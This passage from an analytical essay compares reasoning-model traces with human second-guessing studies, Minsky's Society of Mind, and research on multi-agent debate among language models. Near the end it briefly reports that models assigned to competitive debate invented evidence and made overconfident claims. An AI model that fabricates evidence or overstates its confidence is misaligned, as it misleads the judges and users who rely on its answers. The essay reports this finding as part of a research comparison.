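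Averaging their two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% for students who had argued against themselves and by 0.3% for those who had repeated the task. Averaging a student's estimate with that of another student chosen at random reduced it by 7.1%. Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a second opinion formed by arguing against oneself is worth about half as much as another person's opinion.

This comes close to testing the study's second premise, since one group took an opposing view and the other just thought again. But the difference between the groups depends on how one measures improvement. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, pointed out that the students who simply repeated the task gave exactly the same answer 20% of the time, compared with under 1% in the other group. An identical answer counts as zero improvement, and Herzog and Hertwig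 had used each student's median improvement, which was zero for 29 of the 51 repeaters. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, both groups improved by 5.1 years.

In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accepted that the advantage depends on the measure but defended their own. They argued that people really are reluctant to change an answer, and that the method is partly meant to overcome this. Their defence is sensible, but it leaves the evidence that opposing one's first answer works better than simply answering again rather fragile.

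One of the four steps, deciding whether the first guess was too high or too low, can do harm. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine studies with 8,465 people, some of whom had to answer this question before guessing again. In the first five studies, the average of the two guesses beat the first guess in 47% to 55% of cases without the question and in 46% to 50% with it. People who just guess again tend to move back towards the middle of the scale, which is usually the right direction because most first guesses are too extreme. Those who had to choose a direction more often made a more extreme second guess, which helped on questions whose true answers were extreme.

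*Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* reports five preregistered experiments, with 6,425 adults, on second estimates made from the viewpoint of someone the person often disagrees with. Averaging this estimate with the first helped more than averaging in an ordinary second guess, but imagining a friend who usually agrees added no benefit, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*. A reanalysis with a stricter statistical model found no improvement. Later experiments with 2,884 adults may explain the conflict, because the disagreeing viewpoint helped on difficult questions and hurt on easier ones.

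### Stepping back from oneself

Kim and colleagues rely on self-distancing, which means thinking about one's own situation as an outside observer would. In *Boosting Wisdom* (2012), Ethan Kross and Igor Grossmann asked people looking for work during a recession to think about their career prospects, either from their own viewpoint or from a distance. In a second experiment, committed supporters of a US presidential candidate imagined that candidate losing, either from their own viewpoint or from that of a citizen of Iceland. People who took the distant view more readily acknowledged that their knowledge was limited and that things were likely to change. In the election experiment, they were also more willing to join a group with members from both parties.

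Grossmann and Kross followed this in 2014 with three experiments on 693 people. Participants reasoned more wisely about a friend's relationship troubles than about their own, but self-distancing removed the difference.

Neither paper measured whether people reached correct answers, because questions about a career or an unfaithful partner don't have one. The researchers scored "wise reasoning" by its features, such as admitting uncertainty and considering other people's perspectives. Like counts of conversational behaviours in a trace, these scores can show a change in reasoning but not that the change led to the truth. A third paper that the study cites, by Sun and colleagues (2018), comes closer to measuring correctness. It reports that self-distancing reduced a known bias in how people weigh probabilities in risky choices.

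Self-distancing is also a remedy for being too caught up in one's own affairs to see them clearly. A model solving a number puzzle has no obvious equivalent of this problem.

### The closest human match

The best human match for a reasoning trace is the group of students in Herzog and Hertwig's study who argued against their own first answers. With those answers in front of them, the students assumed that something was wrong, looked for reasons and tried again, all with the same knowledge and biases. DeepSeek-R1 does something similar when it writes "Wait, that can't be right" and reconsiders. Independent guesses by different people are not a close comparison, because each voice in a trace continues from the text before it. Neither are the guesses that Vul and Pashler separated by three weeks, since their value depends on people forgetting.

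If the comparison between the model and a single person holds, the model's gain should be modest and smaller than the gain from consulting a second person. The dispute over what causes the gain would also apply to the model. White and Antonakis found that a plain second attempt did as well as a self-critical one, and the steered model's gain on Countdown may likewise have come from extra attempts.

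However, the human gains come from averaging, whereas a reasoning model normally ends its trace by choosing one answer. Choosing helps only if the thinker can tell which answer is better. Vul and Pashler's participants would have done worse, on average, by switching to their second guesses. Some reasoning models have likewise abandoned sound results when researchers made them continue after "Wait".

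On Countdown problems, the model can do the arithmetic to check whether an attempt was too high or too low, whereas Gaertig and Simmons's participants had to guess. A model may therefore gain much more from second thoughts on such problems than the estimation experiments suggest, though the extra gain would come from the checking and would not need a second voice.

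## How the study relates to Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a person as an enormous number of parts, none of which has a viewpoint, whereas research on second guesses treats a person as one thinker who can change viewpoint. The name "society of thought" clearly echoes his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), but the study takes little else from it. Kim and colleagues devote one sentence of their introduction to Minsky, crediting him with seeing intelligence as "an emergent property of interacting cognitive agents".

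The sentence is accurate, but Minsky's "agents" are far simpler than the voices in a reasoning trace and could not hold a conversation. Some of his other ideas, especially those about what happens when a line of thought fails, fit reasoning models better than the idea the study cites.

### Minds built from mindless parts

The theory grew out of work on a robot that Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. The robot used cameras to view a structure of children's blocks and a mechanical hand to copy it. Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* that this took hundreds of small programs, with names such as Move, See and Grasp, because no single method worked well by itself. For example, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, and also needed information about which objects were likely to be there.

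In the book's *Prologue*, Minsky proposes that a mind consists of many small processes, "each mindless by itself", which he calls agents. His main example, in *The World of Blocks*, is a child building a tower. An agent called Builder controls the job, which is too complicated for one simple agent, so it switches on others. One of these, Add, puts a new block on top by switching on agents that find a block, grasp it and move the hand. Those agents need others too, because the child has to recognise blocks in poor light and avoid knocking over the tower.

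Minsky's Builder seems from the outside to know how to build towers, but it contains only switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky uses the word "agency" for a group of parts considered by what it accomplishes as a unit, and "agent" for a part considered as a piece of the mechanism. He also requires that no agent itself be intelligent. If an agent has to do something complicated, the theorist must replace it with a society of simpler ones, because otherwise the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century "chess-playing machine" that had a person hidden inside.

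### How the parts work together

In *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Office of Naval Research, Minsky (1988) conjectured that most mental work happens inside specialised agencies that "scarcely communicate at all with one another". Each agency represents things in its own way, so it cannot interpret what goes on inside the others. Instead, it learns to use another agency for its effects, which Minsky calls exploitation, much as a driver uses a steering wheel without thinking about the gears and rods.

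Memory works through K-lines, short for "knowledge-lines". When someone solves a problem, a K-line forms and connects to the agents active at the time. Activating the K-line later turns those agents on again and partly restores the earlier state of mind. As Singh points out, this can bring back the false starts as well as the solution.

In *Conflict*, Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker, which knocks towers down. Builder and Wrecker both work under a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, and they conflict when the tower is tall enough for Wrecker but not for Builder. They have no way to debate this. Nygren, in *Glossary of Terms*, reproduces Minsky's principle of noncompromise, which holds that the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. Play-with-Blocks therefore weakens against competitors such as Eat and Sleep. If the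 conflict goes on, one of those competitors takes over, and Builder and Wrecker both lose control.

Noncompromise also plays a part in how children learn. Young children often think that pouring water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one increases the amount, because the agent Tall signals "more". In *Papert's Principle*, Minsky (1988) describes a new manager called Appearance, which passes on "more" from Tall and "less" from another agent, Thin, but sends no signal when both are active. Agents that keep track of where the water came from can then settle the question. Papert's principle, which generalises this example, is that mental growth comes more from new ways of managing existing skills than from new skills.

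People also need to know what not to do. A suppressor blocks a bad idea after it comes up, while a censor detects the state of mind that usually leads to the idea and prevents it from arising. MIT Media Lab's *Society of Mind* (2015), a set of lecture slides, gives the suppressor's message as "Stop thinking that!" and the censor's as "Don't even begin to think that!" Minsky extended this idea to humour. According to *A Minsky Bibliography*'s summary of his paper on jokes, many kinds of joke involve recognising and suppressing faulty ways of thinking.

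Finally, one part of the mind can watch another. Minsky's B-brain is connected only to another part of the brain, the A-brain, and not to the outside world. It only has to detect signs of trouble, such as repetition or too much attention to detail, and does not have to understand the problem the A-brain is working on.

### Criticisms of the theory

Each page of Minsky's book presents a separate idea, and reviewers found it hard to see how the ideas fit together. Kirkus Reviews (1987) complained that Minsky moves on from each speculation before developing it fully, does not explain who makes the final decisions in the "society", and neglects how other people shape a mind's development.

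Minsky rejects the idea that the mind has a final decision-maker. A part that understood everything and made the decisions would be a homunculus, a little person inside the head, and its own intelligence would need explaining. In *Glossary and Bibliography*, at the end of his book, he calls the idea of a homunculus "unproductive and paradoxical".

The complaint about other people is harder to answer. Minsky thinks that parents' praise and blame shape a child's goals, but unlike Mead, he does not treat thinking as a conversation learned from others. Kim and colleagues cite both men in support of the same idea, although Mead explains thought by social life and Minsky by nonsocial mechanisms.

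The theory is also very hard to test. An agent can be any mental process simple enough to understand, so almost any behaviour can be described as the work of agents. Censors make the problem worse because a successful censor leaves nothing to observe, and Minsky acknowledged that "it is hard to study what people do not think". The reviewer in the Los Angeles Times' *Book Review : Reflections on Brains, Computers* could not tell whether Minsky was offering a useful analogy or describing structures that exist in the brain.

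A working program would have made the theory more definite, but Singh found few attempts to build one. By contrast, researchers repeatedly implemented Soar, a rival theory in which Allen Newell tried to explain thinking with a small set of basic mechanisms. Minsky defended his lack of detail in a 1977 paper that Singh quotes. He argued that the field still had poor ideas about how a mind is organised overall, and that details would miss the point until those ideas improved. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but the lack of detail leaves little that an experiment could contradict.

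In his 1988 report, Minsky expected that a single, highly connected network trained on several different kinds of task would suffer more internal interference as it grew. Large language models count against this prediction, because they are single networks that can work on chemistry problems and rewrite sentences, and larger ones have generally done better at both. A weaker form of the prediction could still hold if training divides such a network into specialised parts that interfere little with one another.

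### Agents compared with voices

| | Minsky's agents | Voices in a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ability alone | Nothing that needs thought | Planning, recalling similar reactions, checking |
| Language | Simple signals, with no common code | Ordinary sentences |
| Character | None | A personality profile and an area of expertise |
| Communication | Sparse and mostly indirect | Each voice continues from all the text so far |
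| Conflict | Both rivals lose control | Objections, sometimes followed by reconciliation |
| Number | Too many to fit in a diagram | About three on average |

The most important difference is in the ability of the parts. Minsky wanted to explain how intelligence can come from parts that have none. A voice that can plan a chemical synthesis is already intelligent, so under his rule a theorist would have to break it down further. A society of thought therefore cannot explain where intelligence comes from, which Minsky's society was meant to do. This does not refute the study, because Kim and colleagues are trying to explain why one model reasons better than another when both already know some chemistry.

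Kim and colleagues also differ from Minsky on how to respond to conflict. They count reconciliation as part of good conversation, whereas he advised abandoning both sides and finding another approach. The study's mediation analysis supports neither recommendation, since it found no clear positive association with accuracy for reconciliation or for perspective shifts, which are closer to what Minsky had in mind.

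A trace has more in common with a blackboard system than with Minsky's society, because every voice can use everything written so far. In a blackboard system, several programs with different kinds of knowledge read from and write to a shared store. Singh notes that builders of these systems had serious trouble controlling them and that nobody had made one with hundreds of programs. A trace with three or five voices doesn't need to scale that far, but Minsky designed his theory for societies with thousands of parts.

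A trace also fits a view of problem solving that Minsky and Papert rejected. In 1962 Newell wrote that a problem solver should be "a single personality", like an explorer "having a single context and taking it with him wherever he goes". A model writing a trace has a single context, which consists of the problem and the text so far. Anyone who thinks the voices are just stages in one thinker's work could accept Newell's whole description.

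The study comes closer to an early, unpublished version of Minsky's theory. In a 1976 draft, which Singh quotes, Minsky and Papert begin with the experience of having a conversation with oneself and propose that "these discussions really happen" among "sub-persons". Even in that draft, no agent has significant intelligence by itself. In the version published ten years later, most agents cannot understand one another.

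In *Overlapping Minds*, Minsky remarks that anyone who credits people with a left-brain mind and a right-brain mind must also accept a front-brain mind and a back-brain mind. He would count a part as a separate thing only if the relationships within it have some significant coherence. The study's judge model counts a separate perspective based only on a shift in the text, which is a much weaker requirement. To apply Minsky's standard, researchers could test whether a model's internal activity during one sceptical passage is more like its activity during other sceptical passages than its activity during the planner's passages. In related work, Herrmann and colleagues tried to match eight personas to internal activity and found only a weak fit.

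### Internal features as agents

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds inside a model look more like Minsky's agents than the voices do. There are many of them, each is fairly simple, and few are active at once. In *Partial Mental States*, Minsky likewise treats every agent as either quiet or active, though he allows that real agents might have degrees of activity, as features do. He also expected low-level signals to be meaningful only to the low-level agencies that use them, and impossible to put into words. This may be one reason the study's descriptions of features are so unreliable.

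Even the way signals travel is similar. Minsky suggested that many agents share a bundle of wires, using a scheme devised by the computer scientist Calvin Mooers in which each symbol activates its own random subset of the wires. Suppose there are *n* wires, each symbol uses *k* of them, and *m* symbols are active. The probability that some other symbol appears to be active by accident, because all its wires happen to be on, is roughly

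[1 − (1 − k/n)^m]^k.

With 100 wires and 10 assigned at random to each symbol, the chance that an inactive symbol's wires are all on is about two in a million when three symbols are active and about 1.4% when ten are. The wires can therefore carry far more than 100 different symbols, as long as only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder depends on the same condition. The one in the study has eight times as many features as there are numbers in the activations it describes.

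Minsky was pessimistic about reading such signals. He argued in 1988 that once a network has added several numbers together, nobody can recover them from the total. That is true of sums in general, but if only a few of the possible contributions are present, researchers can often estimate which ones. Sparse autoencoders try to do this, with mixed success.

The comparison fails because an agent is a process and a feature is a pattern. Builder turns on Add, whereas a feature is a direction in the network's activity, and the network's layers turn one pattern into the next. Minsky calls an agent whose output represents a fragment of an idea a "neme", and a feature is like a neme's output rather than the neme itself. The number of features also depends on a choice by the people who built the autoencoder, so we can't use it to tell how many parts the model has.

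### Critics and selectors

Minsky's later book, *The Emotion Machine* (2006), fits reasoning traces better. In it, a critic recognises a type of problem, such as an approach that keeps failing, and a selector turns on the goals, knowledge and methods suited to that problem. Singh, who described the book before its publication, presents selectors as a development of K-lines. Minsky calls each resulting state a "way to think" and counts emotions among these states. He also extends the B-brain into a series of levels, each responding to problems in the levels below it.

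DeepSeek-R1's remark that its starting compound was "not benzene" fits this scheme without a separate character. A critic detects a mistaken assumption, and the model changes how it treats the compound. The scheme can also include voices, because one of Minsky's ways to think is to imagine someone better at the problem and do what that person would do. He treats this as one method among many, useful when a person's own ideas have run out.

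The theory also helps explain why the attempt to make 14 failed. The second voice acted as a critic, but no selector turned on a different method. Even a B-brain that could do hardly any arithmetic could have detected that the sums were repeating.

In the steering experiment, feature 30939 behaved rather like a selector, because amplifying it changed several habits of reasoning at once, but it had no critic to determine when to activate it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* comes much closer to Minsky's design. Its classifier acts as the critic by choosing which skill is needed, and the direction that researchers add acts as the selector. The conclusion in its title is also very close to Papert's principle.

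Researchers could test this part on traces, unlike most of the earlier theory. They could label each failure by type, such as a result that is too high, a repeated attempt or a false assumption, and then label what the model does next. The model has something like critics and selectors if the type of failure predicts its next move, but not if it writes "wait" and tries much the same thing after every kind of failure. Researchers could then check whether models solve more problems when their responses better suit the failures.

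Censors would be much harder than suppressors to detect by having a judge model read the reasoning trace. A suppressor may produce "Wait, that can't be right," but a model that has learned never to start on a bad approach won't write an objection to it. The judge would then find less conflict in the better reasoner's trace. This could be one reason perspective shifts declined late in the study's Countdown training, although there are other possible explanations.

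### Other societies in language-model research

Other researchers had already borrowed Minsky's phrase for groups of complete models. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues used "society of minds" to describe multi-agent debate, in which several instances of a language model read and respond to one another's answers. Minsky had also used the plural "minds" in his 1977 paper, but for parts with little intelligence of their own, whereas each model in Du's debate can attempt the whole problem by itself.

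Also in 2023, Mingchen Zhuge and colleagues proposed "natural language-based societies of mind", with up to 129 members. The members are language models and other networks, including some that work with images, and they solve problems by questioning one another. Because they are specialised, they resemble Minsky's agencies more than identical copies of one model do. But they all communicate in ordinary language, which makes it easy to add new members. Minsky wanted to avoid relying on a common language, because simple agents would first need shared conventions for what its symbols mean.

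Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DialogueReason*, put several agents inside one model, as Kim and colleagues do, but they design the agents and train the model to write a dialogue among them. They say ordinary reasoning models produce monologues with "lost roles". On that view, "wait" could mark a point where a separate agent ought to take over and reflect, but they mainly treat repeated uses of it as a sign that the model cannot keep its attention on one line of thought.

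Shu and colleagues' main example of a monologue model is QwQ-32B, one of the two models in which Kim and colleagues found a society of thought. In one test, Shu and colleagues gave it five science questions at once, including what appears to be the same chemistry problem that Kim and colleagues used for DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B raised the possibility of a different reaction, wrote "Not sure" and moved on to the next question. Kim and colleagues' judge would probably have counted this as a perspective shift, but Shu and colleagues used the trace to illustrate an "attention deficit".

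## One model's internal dialogue compared with debate among several models

Every trace Kim and colleagues analysed came from a single model, so anything the study implies about teams of models is inference. A reasoning model that already produces an internal debate may gain little from a second model. But if conversation is what improves reasoning, a conversation between separate models might work better. Kim and colleagues lean towards the second view, and suggest that builders of multi-agent systems include "diverse perspectives, personalities, and specialized expertise".

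Other researchers have tested debate among several models. In most of their experiments, it added little to a majority vote, and it sometimes lowered accuracy. Debate worked better when the researchers paired different models of similar ability or gave the models information that a single reasoning trace lacks, such as the output of a program.

### From one trace to several models

In this research, an agent is a running instance of a language model with its own context, the text it can read as it writes. The table shows five common arrangements. N is the number of agents, and T is the number of debate rounds after the first answers.

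| Arrangement | Network | What each participant can read | Answers to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reasoning trace | One | The question and everything written so far | 1 |
| One model playing named roles | One | The question and everything written so far | 1 |
| Majority vote | Usually copies of one | The question | N |
| Copies of one model debating | Copies of one | The question and the group's previous answers | N(T + 1) |
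| Different models debating | Several | The question and the group's previous answers | N(T + 1) |

Three agents that debate for two rounds write nine answers, three at the start and three in each round. In a group of N agents, every agent also reads all N answers from the round before, which makes N² answers to read per round, or 25 for a group of five. A vote needs none of this reading, and all its answers can be generated at the same time.

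Copies of one model have the same knowledge, and their outputs differ only because the model chooses each token partly at random. Different models can also contribute what each learned in its own training. In all five arrangements the participants normally receive the same question, so none of them has private information.

### One model playing several characters

Shu and colleagues built the second arrangement, with named characters inside one model. They trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, while prompting it to reason as a dialogue. They also trained a version from a base model. In one example, characters discuss a physics problem in a "Quantum Café", and different characters discuss the next one in a "Theoretical Physics Hall".

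The researchers compared the dialogue version of QwQ-32B with the original, giving each model either one question at a time or ten unrelated questions in a single prompt.

| Questions | Original, one at a time | Dialogue, one at a time | Original, ten together | Dialogue, ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.6% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 73.1% | 26.7% | 37.7% |
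| Graduate-level science | 65.9% | 63.1% | 45.7% | 52.2% |

On single questions, the explicit characters made the model slightly worse. This counts somewhat against the view that conversation improves reasoning, since a clearer conversation did not help. Shu and colleagues also cite Wen and others, who found that structured patterns such as self-debate helped mainly smaller models and could hinder larger ones.

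The dialogue version did better when given several questions at once. The original model sometimes answered only the first question, and its traces for ten AIME problems were only about 3% longer than its traces for one. Changing the scene may just have prompted the model to address each question, and a plain heading might have the same effect. The dialogue version had also received extra training on mathematics, and Shu and colleagues do not report a monologue version with the same training.

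The table contains a better argument for using several agents. Giving the original model its AIME problems one at a time, in separate contexts, raised its accuracy by 48 points compared with giving it ten together, while adding characters raised it by 11 points.

### How multi-agent debate works

Yilun Du and colleagues set out the standard form of multi-agent debate in 2023. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe the procedure in detail:

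1. Each agent answers the question and gives its reasons without seeing the other agents' work.
2. Each agent then reads the others' answers and reasons, along with its own. A prompt tells it to use them "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. If the answers are too long to fit, a model summarises them first.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

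No agent has a side to defend, and each may change its answer in any round. Without steps 2 and 3, the procedure is a majority vote. A fair test must therefore compare debate with a vote, because comparing it with one agent's answer would count the effect of voting as an effect of debate.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, reproduce an exchange that shows how little arguing a debate may involve. Three agents had to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switched, which made "laughter" the majority answer, although nobody had shown that "pleasure" was wrong. One of the agents that switched to "laughter" gave as one reason that another agent had chosen it.

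### Debate against a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured what the discussion adds. They gave five copies of a small instruction-tuned model seven sets of questions, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. In the version of debate shown here, each copy received the answers of all the others. The figures are averages over the seven sets.

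| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Two rounds of debate scored higher than a single agent, but the vote scored higher still, and further debate lowered the score. Qwen's average depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. Without that test, debate and voting both average about 73% for Qwen, while the vote still leads by about 2.5 points for Llama. With a larger Qwen model, the vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics problems and two rounds of debate scored 94.0%.

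Choi and colleagues also gave the agents different personas, which comes close to what Kim and colleagues recommend. On school mathematics problems, a group that included a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer scored 93.7% by voting, 80.3% after two rounds of debate and 74.3% after five. On medical questions, a group that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% by debating and 82.4% by voting. That difference is five questions out of 272, so it is weak evidence that assigned expertise helps.

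### Why talking may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model that works like an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a possible answer, and an agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. After each round, the agent adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen, including its own.

Suppose each of five agents starts with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Each then has a 0.6 chance of being right, so on average three of the five answers are right. Adding them gives an expected six right balls out of ten, which is still 0.6. In general, if an agent has A balls, a chance p of being right, and sees n answers from agents with the same chance, its expected chance after the update is

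(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. An individual debate can still change each agent's chance of being right. The chance rises to 0.8 if all five agents happen to be right and falls to 0.4 if only one is, but these changes cancel out on average.

If five independent agents are each right with probability 0.6, a majority vote is right with probability 0.68. If the agents debate for one round before voting, the probability in this example drops very slightly, to about 0.67, because the debate leaves them all with the same beliefs and an unlucky first round misleads them all. The debate also doubles the number of answers the agents produce.

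The result assumes that the agents whose answers each agent sees are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, and that every answer counts equally, however good the reasons behind it. The second assumption leaves out argument, which helped human groups on provable problems because people gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. If right answers carried more weight than wrong ones, debate would make the agents more accurate.

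The theorem describes what happens if agents judge answers only by how many agents gave them, so it cannot show that debate is useless. The experiments suggest that these models did something close to this, because the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round.

Choi and colleagues then changed the procedure so that any agent that gave a right answer kept it. Qwen's average rose from 70.8% to 82.9% over five rounds. This method is impractical because it requires the answer key. A practical version, in which agents kept answers that matched the majority, reached 76.3% after two rounds. Voting without discussion had already reached 76.9%.

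### Groups that talk themselves out of right answers

In a paper later titled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, comparing them with a single answer from a model told to think step by step. Most of the debate methods used about six model calls per question. Each method did significantly better than the single answer in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. A majority vote over several step-by-step answers usually did best.

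Prompting accounts for part of this result. Two of the methods, including Du's original one, did not explicitly ask the agents to think step by step, and both improved when Zhang and colleagues added that instruction. But voting, the simpler method, still did better because it made better use of extra tokens.

Wynn and colleagues examined how debates go wrong. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared the accuracy of each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate on three sets of questions. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions. Many of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but the largest was not. In that case, the accuracy of a group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on a broad multiple-choice exam.

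The largest improvement was on the same exam, where debate raised the score of a group with one agent of each kind from 57.8% to 63.4%. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% on that exam by itself, so debate recovered a small part of the accuracy lost by giving two weaker models a vote.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Telling the agents that only correct answers would earn a payoff did not stop them from giving in. By contrast, the students in Trouche and colleagues' groups who had solved the puzzle kept their answer even against a united majority.

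### The same amount of thinking

Most of these experiments used instruction-tuned models, so they provide little evidence about reasoning models. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, come closer to comparing one model's internal dialogue with debate among several models. They used models that write out long reasoning, including one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and limited the total reasoning tokens for each system. A single agent could use all of these tokens, while the agents in a team had to share them.

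The table gives average accuracy for four models on two sets of questions that required linking several facts in a chain. In the relay, a planner divides the question into steps, and each agent passes its result to the next.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | One agent | Relay | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

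An allowance of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning, so the first row mostly shows the value of having several answers. At 1,000 tokens the single agent led by three points or more. At 10,000 tokens debate scored nearly as well as the single agent, but the relay did not. The results also varied by model. On the harder set of questions, with the largest allowance, the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.7% alone and 36.0% in debate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.8% alone and 45.8% in debate.

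The token allowance was a maximum, and single agents often used less of it than teams did. It also excluded the tokens agents used to read one another's messages. Both points make the single agents' results more impressive.

Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Let C be everything in one agent's context, Y the right answer, and M the messages that a team writes from C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

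I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a document can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. A single agent that makes perfect use of its context can therefore do at least as well as a team that works from messages.

Perfect use is hard to achieve, and the inequality also doesn't account for the work of finding an answer. In a Countdown puzzle, the numbers and the target already determine which expressions are right, so the context contains all the information needed, but finding one of those expressions is difficult. The inequality doesn't establish whether one agent or several will search better with limited time.

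Tran and Kiela tested what happens when one agent cannot use its context well. When they replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent did better than the relay. When they replaced 70%, the relay did better, possibly because dividing the task into steps helped the agents filter out misleading text. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences instead.

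A single agent and a relay also succeed on partly different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, both were right on 265 of 1,175 questions, only the single agent was right on another 124, and only the relay on another 72. A perfect judge choosing between their answers would score 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. The relay explored about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped it find the answer but sometimes led it away from the question.

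According to Tran and Kiela, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025) reached a compatible conclusion. With computation held equal, teams helped mainly when the model was weak or the task hard. The benefit shrank as models improved and could turn into a loss, partly because coordination uses resources.

### Different models of similar strength

The strongest evidence for debate comes from a task in which models look for mistakes in another model's work. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, paired different models and varied their instructions. In competitive debate, each model defended an assigned verdict before a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, the models tried to agree. In collaborative debate, each model had to supply evidence the other had missed, accept the other's correct points and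 support its own claims with quotations. A program checked the quotations against the text.

The table gives average scores over ten runs for GPT-4o-mini with two partners. Llama-3.1-70B was about as good as GPT-4o-mini at this task, and Mistral-Small was much worse.

| Method | With Llama-3.1-70B | With Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 | 79.4 |
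| Consensus-seeking debate | 82.1 | 76.9 |
| Competitive debate | 62.1 | 42.9 |

When GPT-4o-mini debated collaboratively with a partner of similar ability, the pair scored about 2.6 points higher than the better of the two models alone. The pair also beat a majority vote among one model's answers that used as many tokens, and a vote that pooled many answers from both models. GPT-4o-mini would have done better alone than with the weaker partner.

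The scoring rule makes these gains harder to interpret. It is

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

where P is the share of flagged responses that really contain a mistake and R is the share of mistaken responses that the system flags. R counts for more, so the rule rewards suspicion. If 60% of responses contained mistakes, a system that flagged every response would score 0.88. On one of the three tasks, human checkers scored 84.9 by this rule and GPT-4o-mini scored 89.1, although the humans were well ahead on a measure that weights P and R equally.

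Chen and colleagues found that competing debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, while debaters who sought consensus tended to repeat each other. They also present a proof that ranks collaborative debate first and competitive debate last. But they define competitive debate by its worst possible outcome for the judge and the other two kinds by their best, so the ranking follows largely from the definitions. The experiments are better evidence, but they do not rule out competitive debate in general, because it helped a judge find the truth in earlier work that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

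Collaboration helped less on mathematics. Two small models working together scored 90.6% on school problems, while the better of the two scored 90.8% alone with the same number of calls.

Zhang and colleagues also found a benefit from mixing models, but it depends on the comparison. When each agent in Du's procedure used either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B at random, average accuracy across the nine benchmarks rose to 76.7%, compared with the 72.5% that the two models averaged with single step-by-step answers. But GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 77.0% with single answers, so someone who knew it was the better model could have used it once per question and done about as well.

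### What another agent can add

Several agents have the clearest advantage when the work divides into separate parts. A model given ten unrelated AIME problems in one context did far worse than the same model given them one at a time. Ten agents could each work on one problem simultaneously, without needing to communicate.

An agent can also bring in results from outside the discussion, such as the output of a program. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a method called AgentVerse scored 85.6% on one set of programming tasks with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 78.1% for a single step-by-step answer. AgentVerse runs the programs its agents write and shows them the results, which most debate methods do not. A single agent with the same tool might have gained as much, so the test does not isolate the effect of using several agents.

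Private information should give a team a similar advantage. If two agents have read different documents, neither agent's context contains everything, and Tran and Kiela's inequality no longer favours one agent over the pair. None of these debate experiments divided the evidence this way. Human groups often fail to bring up what only one member knows, so a team of models might also need instructions to share what each one knows.

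A separate checker that has not read the original reasoning cannot be misled by it, unlike a voice later in the same trace. But a copy of the same model tends to make the same errors, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the checker should be a different model of comparable ability.

A reasoning model can already try another approach, check a sum or return to an earlier step within its trace, with all its previous working in view. A relay of agents has to pass that working along in messages, and in Tran and Kiela's tests the relay lost about four points at the larger allowances.

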